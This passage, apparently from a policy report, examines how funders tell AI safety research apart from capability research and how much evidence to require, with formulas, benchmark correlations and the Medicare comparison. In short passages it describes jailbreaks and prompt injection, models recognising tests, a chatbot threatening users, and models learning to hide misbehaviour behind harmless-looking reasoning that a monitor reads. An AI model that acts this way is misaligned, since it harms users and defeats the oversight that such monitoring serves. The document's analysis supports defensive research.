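| Purpose test | Which harm the project aims to reduce, and how | Specialists in the field | Capability research with a persuasive safety story | Useful work by people with another motive |
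| Differential test | Measured effects on both safety and general capability | Evaluators with access to the models and enough computing power | Work whose capability gains appear later, or outside the benchmarks | Work too early to measure |

### Topic lists and stated purposes

A topic list is the easiest boundary to enforce, and the 2025 tax proposal uses a list of eight areas. But well-informed people write different lists. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists twelve problems, and adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to deliberate attempts to fool it, is among those it rates most important. A year later, the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) safety programme left out research on defending AI against adversaries. Lists also go out of date. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control up to July 2024, so a list based on what companies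 were publishing would have omitted control.

A careful list sets limits within each field. Hendrycks and Mazeika's entry for AI in cyber defence includes programs that detect threats. It excludes automated penetration testers, which look for ways into a system, because attackers could reuse them. Hendrycks and Mazeika would also downgrade research on tools to improve political leaders' judgement if its capability spillover proved hard to avoid. Each limit makes the list more accurate but requires more technical knowledge from the official who applies it.

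A purpose test can admit unlisted fields, but it depends on the applicant's account of why the work matters. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) doubt the value of such accounts. For several fields, they give arguments that sound equally good for and against treating the work as separate from capability. A supporter of robustness research can say that resistance to poison doesn't make a person cleverer, while a critic can reply that a model nobody can fool must understand the world better. When Ren and colleagues measured whether robustness was separate from capability, the answer depended on the kind of attack.

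Capability research can acquire a safety label in several ways. Readers assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes is safety work. Companies under public pressure report whichever safety scores improved, and researchers reword their proposals to suit grantmakers. A test that judges work by its purpose is especially vulnerable to rewording, because the applicant writes the main evidence. It can also exclude good work. If an engineer makes a model report its uncertainty more accurately to please a bank, the benefit is the same as if the engineer had done it out of fear of a catastrophe.

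Few public bodies have staff who could tell when a well-written statement of purpose is misleading. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, collected 40,514 US federal grant notices from 2009 to 2024 and found 407 that funded or encouraged AI. Only nine set conditions specific to AI. In one notice, the State Department restricted AI projects partly because it had no expert to assess them. The data do not include NSF, which is better placed than most agencies to assess such work because it funds computer science.

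### The National Science Foundation's rule

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, combined parts of all three tests. It offered $20 million over two years to American universities and non-profits. A learning-enabled system is any system with a component that learns from data, such as a self-driving car or a hospital's diagnostic software. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant to cover $5 million of the $20 million.

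The call named some notions of safety, including robustness, reliability under uncertainty and resistance to rare but severe events, and then excluded four kinds of proposal:

- projects that apply existing machine learning without addressing safety characteristics;
- projects on learning-enabled systems that do not also focus on safety;
- projects that raise safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics";
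- research on securing these systems against adversaries.

The third exclusion is a differential test stated in words. Suppose one team wants to reduce collisions by making a car's cameras better at recognising pedestrians. NSF would probably have excluded this project, even if it saved many lives, because accuracy is a standard performance measure. Another team wants the car to slow down when it notices that a scene is unlike anything in its training. That project qualifies because it makes the car safer without making it better at recognising objects. The exclusion makes sense for a funder with little money, since carmakers already have good reasons to pay for accuracy.

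NSF also required applicants to justify the learned components, state in plain English what "safe" meant for the whole system, and explain why that property mattered. They had to identify the conditions under which the system would meet that definition, provide a technique for establishing how far it did, and plan a rigorous validation. Projects with grants above $800,000 had to include an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section.

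Applicants did not have to measure general capability under any of these requirements, so reviewers had to judge from the proposal whether safety gains came "primarily" from better performance, and they could easily disagree in good faith. Of the three example bids, the interpretability bid would have qualified because NSF explicitly welcomed methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. The mathematicians could have qualified if they had included the AI system that sends instructions to the power grid in their study. The filter company would not have qualified, both because it is a company and because its filter defends against hostile users.

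In the first round, NSF funded 11 projects with $10.9 million, slightly more than the nine awards and $10 million it had planned for the year. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison set out to detect data that differ from what a system normally receives. A Princeton team proposed a supervisor that watches robots and intervenes when necessary, and Virginia Tech and Berkeley focused on power systems. The University of Virginia's project tests self-driving software with rare but realistic scenarios and repairs the failures. Only two of the project descriptions, from Harvard and from a team at UCLA and Illinois, centre on AI that generates text or other sequences. The evidence rules may have contributed to this, because "safe" is much easier to define precisely for a car than for a chatbot.

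The second deadline for NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme passed in January 2024. That September, Adams (2024) reported in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois had received $800,000 to work on monitoring and certifying large general-purpose models. NSF's page now lists the programme as archived, without giving a reason or naming a successor. It may have ended only because its two years of planned funding ran out. Testing whether the by-product clause worked would require comparing how the funded and rejected projects affected capabilities.

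### How to tell whether a safety score is really a capability score

Ren and colleagues tried to replace verbal judgement with measurement. They used a five-step method to test whether the models that score well on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, are simply the more capable ones.

1. Test a group of models on several benchmarks of general ability and put the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine and common sense, among other subjects.
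2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because its numbers are larger.
3. Find the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component. With Bᵢⱼ as the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and wⱼ as that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ. For the chat models, this single number captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in results.
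4. Test the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.
5. Compare the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. If there are n models and no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1).

With five models, identical rankings give a correlation of 1, or 100 per cent. If the top two models swap places in one ranking, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation falls to 90 per cent. A complete reversal gives −100 per cent.

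Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied tracked capability closely. They treat correlations below 40 per cent as low. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. For comparison, the researchers note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent.

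| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena) | 78.7%; 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Hard questions for research on supervising advanced AI (GPQA; QuALITY) | 77.7%; 88.8% |
| Coping with tricky or altered text (ANLI; AdvGLUE; AdvGLUE++) | 81.5%; 65.5%; 45.8% |
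| Avoiding social bias (three benchmarks) | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass safeguards (three kinds) | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP, three subjects) | −87.5% to −81.1% |

When a safety score correlates highly with capability, it will probably rise without public money as developers build stronger models. Ren and colleagues therefore advise researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow. Jailbreaks were one such problem, since the more capable models in the sample resisted them no better. NSF's exclusion of adversaries therefore ruled out a field in which many projects would have passed the differential test.

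Funders should also interpret a negative correlation carefully. The benchmark on weapons and cyberattacks tests knowledge and counts wrong answers as safer, so a model that knows nothing can earn a perfect safety score. A funder who pays for work to reduce the number of correct answers should check that the model can still answer ordinary questions about biology.

### What a correlation leaves open

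The correlation describes a benchmark across a group of models. A funder wants to know about a method, and the two can come apart. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, provides a clear case. A common measure called the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. In the simplest case, for a model that is right with probability p and always states confidence c, the score is

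(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and says "60 per cent" is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that is right 95 per cent of the time and says "85 per cent" scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. The second model looks far better despite being worse calibrated. Across real language models, Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. The correlation was only 20.1 per cent for an alternative measure that uses just the calibration part.

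If a researcher adjusts the second model so that it says "95 per cent", its Brier score improves from 0.0575 to 0.0475 and its accuracy stays the same, so the entire gain is in calibration. The Brier score can therefore detect a separate safety effect within one model, even though it looks useless for this purpose when comparing different models. Ren and colleagues accept this use of the score, but they point out that research communities tend to forget to hold the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. This is less of a risk for a funder, which can make holding the model constant a condition of the grant.

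Ren and colleagues judge supervision research too harshly. They conclude that many of its methods are repackaged capability work, because stronger models score higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But GPQA's creators made the questions hard so that researchers could test whether people can get reliable answers from a system with more knowledge than they have. The relevant result is how much a supervision method helps those people, which the model's own score doesn't measure.

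A low correlation can also mislead. A technique that makes models harder to jailbreak might also make them cheaper to train, and the jailbreak benchmark would measure only the first effect.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and compares model rankings on those described as measuring the same concept. The rankings agreed consistently for capability concepts but not for safety concepts. Even well-made safety benchmarks could disagree, because a concept such as fairness may have several independent parts. When rankings differ this way, an applicant who can choose the benchmark after the experiment will often find one that gives a good result, so funders should name the benchmarks in advance.

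*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits tests of AI agents. In one analysis, a single component explained 48.7 per cent of the variation. On that component, two safety measures (avoiding false alarms and resisting instructions hidden in data) pointed in the same direction as capability, while a benchmark of agents' willingness to help with harmful tasks pointed the other way. But with a rank-based method, the component's share fell to 40.8 per cent and a standard statistical check found no common factor. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Agent safety doesn't seem to be a single quantity that funders could score with one number.

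The source of the capability scores mattered too. In the same audit, MMLU, a well-known knowledge test, had a weight of 0.42 in the component when the analysis used developer-reported scores and 0.74 when it used harmonised scores. A funder that runs a differential test should therefore have all the models tested under the same conditions. It should also not reuse Ren and colleagues' percentages, because they come from models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now well behind the leading systems.

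### Judging a single method

Hendrycks and Mazeika's approach is closer to what a funder needs because it is based on what a method changes. They advise researchers to measure a method's effect on a safety goal and on general ability, and to improve what they loosely call the safety-capabilities ratio. They give no formula, and ranking methods by a literal ratio would favor trivial work. A method that adds 0.5 safety points and 0.05 capability points has a ratio of 10, while one that adds 5 and 1 has a ratio of only 5.

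They also say that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway, and this is easier to turn into a number. If b is the number of safety points that models usually gain with each extra point of capability, the additional improvement is

D = ΔS − b × ΔC

where ΔS is the method's effect on safety and ΔC its effect on capability. Suppose that b is 2. A method that adds 5 safety points and 1 capability point has a D of 3. A method that adds 8 and 4 has a D of 0, because an ordinary, more capable model would have been just as safe. The formula has a loophole, since a method that merely weakens a model without changing its safety score gets a positive D. The funder should require a minimum gain in safety as well.

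Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipate the objection that researchers sometimes need stronger models to study long-term dangers. They reply that many neglected problems don't require stronger models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities. Their reply is persuasive for most grants, but less so when the danger appears only in the strongest systems. In that case, giving researchers access to an existing model would make more sense than paying them to build a better one.

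The pair also designed a 15-question form that researchers fill in about their own safety papers. Eight questions cover how the work might reduce catastrophic risk, including whether the findings are fragile, whether the method depends on reliable people, and whether competition would discourage its use. Six cover the balance between safety and capability. In one of these, researchers describe how their work might hasten the dangers it is meant to reduce. Another covers whether the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, such as efficiency, reasoning and planning. Seven of the 15 questions need written answers, the other eight are boxes that flag a possible problem, and no single answer is decisive.

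One of their five completed examples concerns adversarial training, which makes an image classifier more robust by training it on pictures with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. They explain the long-term benefit by saying that an AI system pursuing a flawed stand-in for what people want would exploit every weakness in it, so researchers need to know how to build objectives that withstand this. They leave the boxes for capability spillover empty because the method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and requires considerably more computation for training. In the answer on how the work could hasten danger, they acknowledge that other research on adversarial training had improved language models, but they treat this as an isolated case outside the paper. A stricter assessor might have counted it, since funding a method also supports what others build on it.

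They do tick the box for competitive pressure. Most real-world image classifiers did not use adversarial training because of its drawbacks, and the form's guidance describes methods under strong competitive pressure as unviable without firm regulation. Methods can therefore score highest on the differential test even if no developer will adopt them.

### Preference training under the three tests

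Training on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the hardest method to classify as safety work or other work. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people will like. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

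Supporters argue that preference training made models safer, partly because it is difficult to write down what people want. A system that follows a written objective exactly may do something its makers would hate, whereas preference training lets it learn from their reactions. Developers have used preference training to make chatbots more honest and less harmful, as well as more helpful. Supporters also distinguish what a system can do from how easily people can direct it, and say preference training improves the second.

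Critics reply that people prefer cleverer answers, so training on their preferences rewards cleverness. Much of the feedback concerns commercial tasks such as summarising and writing code, and satisfying people's immediate preferences can produce flattery or addiction. Ren and colleagues' results support part of this criticism. Rankings on the two preference benchmarks followed general capability, and some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models on one of them. Calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher on average in chat models than in the base models they are made from. But a benchmark of preferred answers is weak evidence of whether the same training taught a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent, so these results can't show that preference training had no safety effect.

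*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) shows how the three tests apply to such work. It studied what happens when the people giving feedback are experts in different things, using four simulated teachers. Always choosing the best-informed teacher, rather than one at random, raised the average reward from 259 to 890 in a simulated walking task. In a pole-balancing task, it raised the average from 396 to 756, although results varied widely between the five runs.

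The project would qualify under a topic list that includes alignment. It would also pass a purpose test, because it aims to prevent mistakes in fields that need specialist supervision, such as nuclear engineering. It would not pass a differential test as it stands, because both results measure the system's task performance and the experiment did not test the argued safety benefit.

When Daniels-Koch and Freedman completed Hendrycks and Mazeika's form, they wrote that they expected better preference training to reduce risk overall, partly because it could help AI systems do safety research, where success is hard to measure. They also acknowledged that it had brought significant capability gains and could plausibly hasten dangerous AI, and they cited Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing view. A reviewer can see from an honest form like this what the dispute is about, but a funder that penalised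 such admissions would soon receive less honest forms.

Preference training is too broad a category for funders to accept or reject as a whole. They should reject a proposal to make chatbots more pleasant, because companies already pay for that work. They could fund a proposal to train models to admit uncertainty or resist jailbreaks if the team compares two copies of the same base model, one trained on general preferences and the other on the safety preferences, using the same amount of computing power for each.

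Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest avoiding the spillover by training on lasting human values instead of preferences about tasks. That would not be enough on its own, because scores for recognising everyday ethics correlated 82.2 per cent with capability, while scores for harmful choices and flattery got worse as capability rose. A funder would therefore need to test how the trained model behaves, not only whether it can tell right from wrong.

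## Setting the standard of evidence

A project can qualify as safety work without making anything safer, so a funder also has to decide how likely a method must be to work before it deserves support. No single threshold would work for every kind of support. A university group with a new way of reading a model's internals has no results yet, because the grant is meant to produce them. A company that claims a tax credit for running a filter wants the public to pay for an effect it says the filter already has. A funder that applied a standard strict enough for the company to both would shut out the university group, and if it relaxed that standard to admit the group, it would also pay for filters that do nothing.

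### The break-even probability

Suppose a method works with probability p and brings a benefit B if it does. If it doesn't work, it may do harm H through false assurance, for example because a developer trusts a useless filter and releases a model that it would otherwise have held back. The support costs C either way, so its average value is

pB − (1 − p)H − C

This is above zero, and the funder should pay, when

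p > (C + H) / (B + H)

With a benefit of £50 million, a harm of £10 million and a cost of £15 million, the break-even probability is 25/60, or about 42 per cent. If failure does no harm, it falls to 15/50, or 30 per cent. The table gives invented figures for four kinds of support.

| Support | Benefit if it works | Harm if it doesn't | Cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research grant | £50m | none | £0.2m | 0.4% |
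| Large research programme | £50m | none | £15m | 30% |
| Credit for deploying a method | £50m | £10m | £15m | 42% |
| Credit for a method that many people rely on | £50m | £100m | £15m | 77% |

The benefit of the early grant is net of what others pay to make the research usable. A funder that applied the 42 per cent threshold everywhere would reject a £200,000 grant with a 5 per cent chance of success, although the grant is worth £2.3 million on average. If it applied the 0.4 per cent threshold everywhere instead, it would fund a £15 million deployment credit with the same chance of success and lose £22 million on average.

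Nineteen in 20 of those small grants would fail, so the funder has to judge them as a group. Twenty of them would cost £4 million and produce one success on average, but there is a 36 per cent chance that all 20 would fail. A minister who expects a success from every round will end such a programme too early.

Reviewers will often disagree about p, but the formula shows which disagreements matter. If their estimates for the deployment credit range from 50 to 90 per cent, every reviewer has reason to fund it. If the estimates range from 20 to 60 per cent, the funder needs either more evidence or a way to choose between the estimates.

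A funder should count only the benefit and harm that its support would cause. If there is an even chance that the company would have installed the filter anyway, the expected benefit and harm both halve while the cost to the public stays the same, and the break-even probability rises from 42 to 67 per cent. Funders therefore have a reason to demand stronger evidence when their support is less likely to change what happens. A funder can also lower the break-even probability by reducing the harm. For instance, it could forbid grant holders from advertising an unproven method as a safeguard, so that nobody relies on it too soon.

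### When to buy evidence first

A funder can also pay for a test and decide afterwards. For example, a method might cost £15 million and have a 30 per cent chance of success, with a benefit of £50 million if it works and no harm if it fails. Funding it at once gains nothing on average, because 30 per cent of £50 million is £15 million, the same as the cost. If a £2 million pilot would reveal for certain whether the method works, the funder would go ahead in three cases out of ten, gaining £35 million each time, and stop in the other seven. The average gain would be £10.5 million, or £8.5 million after paying for the pilot.

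Real pilots make mistakes. If this one gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the method works, the calculation has four steps:

1. The method works and passes in 24 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.8).
2. The method doesn't work but passes anyway in 14 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.2).
3. The funder therefore pays £15 million in 38 per cent of cases, an average of £5.7 million, and receives £50 million in 24 per cent, an average of £12 million.
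4. After the £2 million for the pilot, the plan is worth £4.3 million.

Passing the pilot raises the chance that the method works from 30 to 63 per cent, and failing lowers it to about 10 per cent. The pilot is worth its price because the two results lead to different decisions. The same pilot can be a waste of money when the funder is already fairly sure whether the method works.

| Chance of success before testing | Fund at once | Perfect pilot first | 80% pilot first |
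|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −£10m | £1.5m | −£1.9m |
| 30% | £0 | £8.5m | £4.3m |
| 50% | £10m | £15.5m | £10.5m |
| 90% | £30m | £29.5m | £28m |

If a method starts with a 90 per cent chance of working, it would still have a 69 per cent chance after failing the imperfect pilot. The funder would go ahead whatever the result, so it would have spent £2 million on a pilot that couldn't affect its decision. At 10 per cent, the funder does better to reject the method without a test. The 80 per cent pilot is the best choice only when the initial chance of success is between about 16 and 53 per cent. Disputed methods often fall in that range, since there would be little dispute about a method that nearly everyone expected to work or to fail.

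The risk of false assurance strengthens the case for a pilot. If failure would cause £10 million of harm, immediately funding the method with a 30 per cent chance of working loses £7 million on average, while running the imperfect pilot first still gives the plan a value of £2.9 million.

Delay weakens the case for a pilot. By the time the pilot ends, developers may have moved on to a different kind of model, or the harm may already have happened, and the funder would then have to use the reduced benefit in its calculation. In the example without false assurance, the imperfect pilot stops being worthwhile once waiting cuts the benefit from £50 million to below about £32 million. A funder should therefore ask for the quickest test that could change its decision, which may not be the most thorough one.

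### A ladder of evidence

Officials can check what kind of evidence an applicant has, but they can't observe a probability. A funder can therefore set out four levels of evidence and make larger and firmer funding commitments at each higher level. The amounts in the table are illustrative.

| Evidence so far | What the applicant must show | Suitable support | Amount per project |
|---|---|---|---|
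| Plausible mechanism | Why the method should work, and what result would refute it | Planning grant or small research grant | Up to £100,000 |
| Laboratory effect | A gain over the ordinary alternative in a controlled test | Research grant with milestones, and computing time | £100,000 to £1m |
| Independent replication on current models | The same gain when another team runs the test and attackers know the method | Larger grant, prize or trial purchase | £1m to £5m |
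| Effect in deployment | Less harm among real users than without the method | Full procurement or a tax credit | In proportion to the measured benefit |

Each payment should fund the work needed to reach the next level of evidence. A team with only a plausible mechanism gets enough for a first experiment, and a team with a laboratory result gets enough to repeat it at a useful scale and to help outsiders check it.

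Independent replication matters because developers of a defence tend to test it against attacks they already know. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how developers train a model to resist known attacks and attackers then find new ones. Members of the public submitted over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models to one project. The review also charts developers' own figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Attackers' success rate within ten attempts fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high.

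An effect replicated in the laboratory may still disappear in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. They also cite research in which harmful behaviour by chatbots was more common in languages with little training data. A filter tested only in English may be much less effective for people who write in Swahili.

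The three example bids are at different levels on the review's evidence, which runs to December 2025. Content filters are closest to the top. Developers already use them widely, and Bengio and colleagues call them very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although some attacks defeat them. Interpretability is at the level of a laboratory effect. Its tools helped evaluators find harmful behaviour in one proof of concept, but developers have made little use of it in products. Proofs about large AI models are still at the level of a plausible mechanism because current techniques don't scale to models of that size.

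The mathematicians have an easier task because their proof concerns a power grid's controller, not an AI model. A valid proof doesn't need replication, but someone should check its assumptions. For their bid, the equivalent of replication would be having independent engineers look for ways the real grid differs from its mathematical description.

Funders shouldn't treat widespread use of a method as evidence that it reduces harm in deployment. Adoption shows that companies find the method worth using. Almost all leading developers use adversarial training, for example, yet their models remain vulnerable. To show that a method reduces harm, somebody has to compare similar users with and without it, or the same service before and after it was introduced.

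Evidence from deployment may not arrive in time to prevent a rare disaster. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before its tenth launch destroyed it in 1986. Even if every launch had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39 per cent. Similarly, a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a safeguard against catastrophes works. For such safeguards, a funder could accept simulated attacks by independent teams as the highest level of evidence, and keep paying for new attacks as models change.

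### Medicare's experience with conditional support

The best-documented comparison comes from Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to find a new treatment safe and effective before a company can sell it. Medicare then decides whether the treatment is "reasonable and necessary" for its own patients, who are often older and have more illnesses than the people in the company's trials. A treatment can therefore pass the FDA's test without enough evidence to show whether it meets Medicare's.

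Since 2005 Medicare has been able to cover treatments conditionally, under a scheme called coverage with evidence development. It pays for a treatment only if patients receive it in an approved study or doctors collect additional data, according to the *National Coverage Determination Process & Timeline* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be a public body that pays hospitals to use a filter only if they record what it blocks and let independent researchers analyse the records.

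This attractive idea has a poor record. *Coverage With Evidence Development* (2022), a review in the *American Journal of Managed Care*, examined all 27 programmes that Medicare had started by 2022. In four, after four to 12 years, Medicare judged the evidence adequate, dropped the study requirement and kept paying. In two others, it withdrew national coverage after 10 and 13 years and left the decision to regional contractors. The other 21 were still open. Some were recent, but the oldest had run for 16 years.

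Four of the 27 never had a study of any kind. One was home oxygen for cluster headaches, which Medicare agreed to cover in 2011 for patients in approved research. No company stood to earn much from oxygen and nobody set up a trial, so patients had almost no way to get the treatment. Medicare ended the arrangement ten years later. A condition that nobody has the money or motive to meet has the same effect as a refusal, but the funder may not realize this for a decade.

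Producing evidence didn't guarantee a decision either. Researchers ran six trials of artificial hearts, but Medicare still withdrew national coverage. Medicare kept its study requirement for replacing heart valves through a catheter, even though the questions were clear and many studies had been done and results published. In a white paper, the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen describes a later case, brain scans for a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. After a decade and more than 30 published papers, Medicare dropped the study requirement in 2023 but left coverage to its regional contractors. The company calls the scheme a "black hole" for many products, though the industry prefers coverage without conditions.

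The review traces the failures to questions that Medicare could have settled at the start but often didn't: who would pay for the studies, when it would look at the results, and which results would be good enough. Companies hesitated to fund research that had no end date and might lose them their coverage. Collecting data was also a burden. Hospitals entered records of implanted defibrillators into a national register for more than 12 years, but this never became routine, and many had a strong reason to stop when Medicare dropped the requirement in 2018.

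The defibrillator register progressed as far as it did because a few manufacturers could gain a large new market if the results were good. Companies that sell filters have a similar motive. If a method earns its developers little, a public body that wants to offer conditional support has to pay for the study as well as the method.

The Alliance for Aging Research, an advocacy group, called on CMS to stop using the scheme in Medicare, while other commenters wanted stricter studies. CMS reports that many commenters asked how it would judge surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as a change in a scan, that stand in for a benefit patients would notice. AI safety benchmarks similarly stand in for fewer accidents, so an AI funder would also have to decide which ones to accept.

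Before making a first conditional payment, an AI funder should write down the question, who will collect the data, who will pay for it, the date of the decision, and the result that would count as success. It also needs a rule for what happens if the date passes without an answer.

### What AI safety funders ask for now

The Alignment Project selects proposals in two stages, according to AISI's *How to apply*. Applicants first submit a short expression of interest, which assessors judge on five criteria: relevance to the fund's aims, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and whether the team and budget are likely to be adequate for the work. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor from AISI. A panel that excludes the sponsor makes the final assessment, and each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own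 criteria.

AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those. The first results were due just one week after the deadline for expressions of interest. In that time, assessors can identify irrelevant or unrealistic ideas, but they can't do much to establish whether a method works. AISI therefore rejected most applicants at the stage when it had the least information about their proposals. That is defensible for small grants with low break-even probabilities, but less so for the largest grants.

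None of the five criteria requires existing evidence that the method works. An applicant with a convincing plan and no results can get £50,000 to £1 million, the range given in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). On the ladder above, the fund will therefore pay laboratory-level amounts for a plausible mechanism. Like AISI's Challenge Fund, it pays in arrears as teams meet milestones, but a team can meet a milestone by completing the work, without showing that the method succeeded.

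The innovation criterion also discourages the replications a funder needs before it makes a larger commitment. AISI wants proposals to be original and to go beyond incremental improvements, so a team that offers to repeat somebody else's experiment on this year's models would do badly. A separate budget for replication would solve this, and it could be small because the second team doesn't have to invent the method.

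Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, varied its standard by topic in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites, and said it would have a "high bar" for three. It also set a higher bar for funding new organisations. The call, which closed in 2025, is still one of the clearest published examples of a variable standard.

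The three daggered areas were new model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to making superintelligent systems safe. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the call, describes these areas as promising in the abstract. But the foundation thought the first two had attracted more intellectual interest than their prospects justified, and that the third had not made clear progress. It also admitted that its staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from off-target ones.

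That last reason concerns the funder's knowledge and would apply even if the topics were excellent. Suppose one proposal in ten is useful. If reviewers judge both good and bad proposals correctly 80 per cent of the time, 31 per cent of the proposals they approve will be useful, just above the 30 per cent that the £15 million programme in the first table needs. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 14 per cent. A funder whose reviewers are this unreliable can hire better ones, ask for more convincing proposals, or spend less on each proposal.

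Open Philanthropy combined the last two for the new approaches to superintelligence. It expected to consider planning grants of three or six months, in which applicants would write a fuller proposal, consult advisers and look for partners. They would run a small pilot only in rare cases. The funder mainly learns about the plan and the team from such a grant, and may learn little about whether the idea works.

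For some topics, the foundation specified the test. It thought existing unlearning methods "utterly fail" to remove dangerous knowledge. To qualify, researchers had to judge a method by whether an attacker who had full access to the model's weights, but not the deleted information, could recover that information. A method that only stops a chatbot from answering questions would fail. This requirement costs the funder nothing and makes results from different projects comparable.

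Schmidt Sciences treats the standard of evidence as a research problem. In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), it asks researchers what evidence would justify relying on an evaluation or a lie detector for AI models, how to stress-test that justification, and what would prove it wrong. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists two tiers of funding, one up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to over $5 million. Good answers would help every other funder, because each now has to invent its own standard.

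### Whether demanding evidence delays needed action

Governments and researchers have argued about standards of evidence mostly when debating regulation. Casper and colleagues were responding to, among others, a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" when governments pursue "highly committal policy". California's governor made a similar argument that year when he vetoed an AI safety bill.

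Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for evidence will systematically neglect some dangers. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, fixed its Bing chatbot after it threatened users in 2023 but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily count a model's openly prejudiced statements, for instance, while subtler associations persist. And industries such as tobacco have often called for more research to delay regulation.

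They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to technology companies that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. Companies that want to avoid regulation gain when governments demand a lot of evidence. Subsidies create the opposite conflict of interest, because a company that sells filters gains when governments demand very little.

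Casper and colleagues make their strongest argument by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. But process rules, such as a duty to register large models or report incidents, produce evidence at fairly low cost, so not having enough of it is a reason to adopt them. The same distinction applies to subsidies. A grant for a first experiment produces evidence and is easy to end, so lack of evidence is a poor reason to refuse it. A ten-year tax credit for deployment is a major commitment, and Bommasani's group and their critics hold similar views on that point.

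Their argument applies less well to the choice of remedy, because it mainly concerns how much proof of a danger a government needs before it acts. A funder can accept on fairly weak evidence that AI may help people make biological weapons and still want strong evidence that a particular filter would stop them.

Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Their survey of safeguards supports caution about acting early, because they find little evidence on how well safeguards perform across the many real uses of AI, and developers vary widely in how much they disclose. More research won't necessarily fill this gap, because much of the necessary data belongs to the companies. A funder can make access to such data a condition of payment.

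The review also describes a safeguard that can get worse through use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads this text can catch misleading or harmful plans. But if developers train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to misbehave while its written reasoning still looks harmless. A tax credit that rewarded companies for high scores on such a monitor could encourage that training, and the public would then be paying for higher scores on a monitor that no longer gave useful warnings.

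Supporters of early action can answer that a greater danger justifies a lower threshold, and under the break-even formula they are partly right. If the danger is twice as serious, a method that works does twice as much good. In the deployment example, raising the benefit from £50 million to £100 million would lower the break-even probability from 42 to 23 per cent. But false assurance also does more damage when the danger is greater. If the harm doubles too, the threshold falls only to 29 per cent. If harm and benefit keep rising in proportion, the threshold in this example can't fall below H / (B + H), which is one in six. If a safeguard's failure would do as much harm as its success would prevent, the limit is one in two.

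## Weighing safety gains against lost usefulness, privacy and openness

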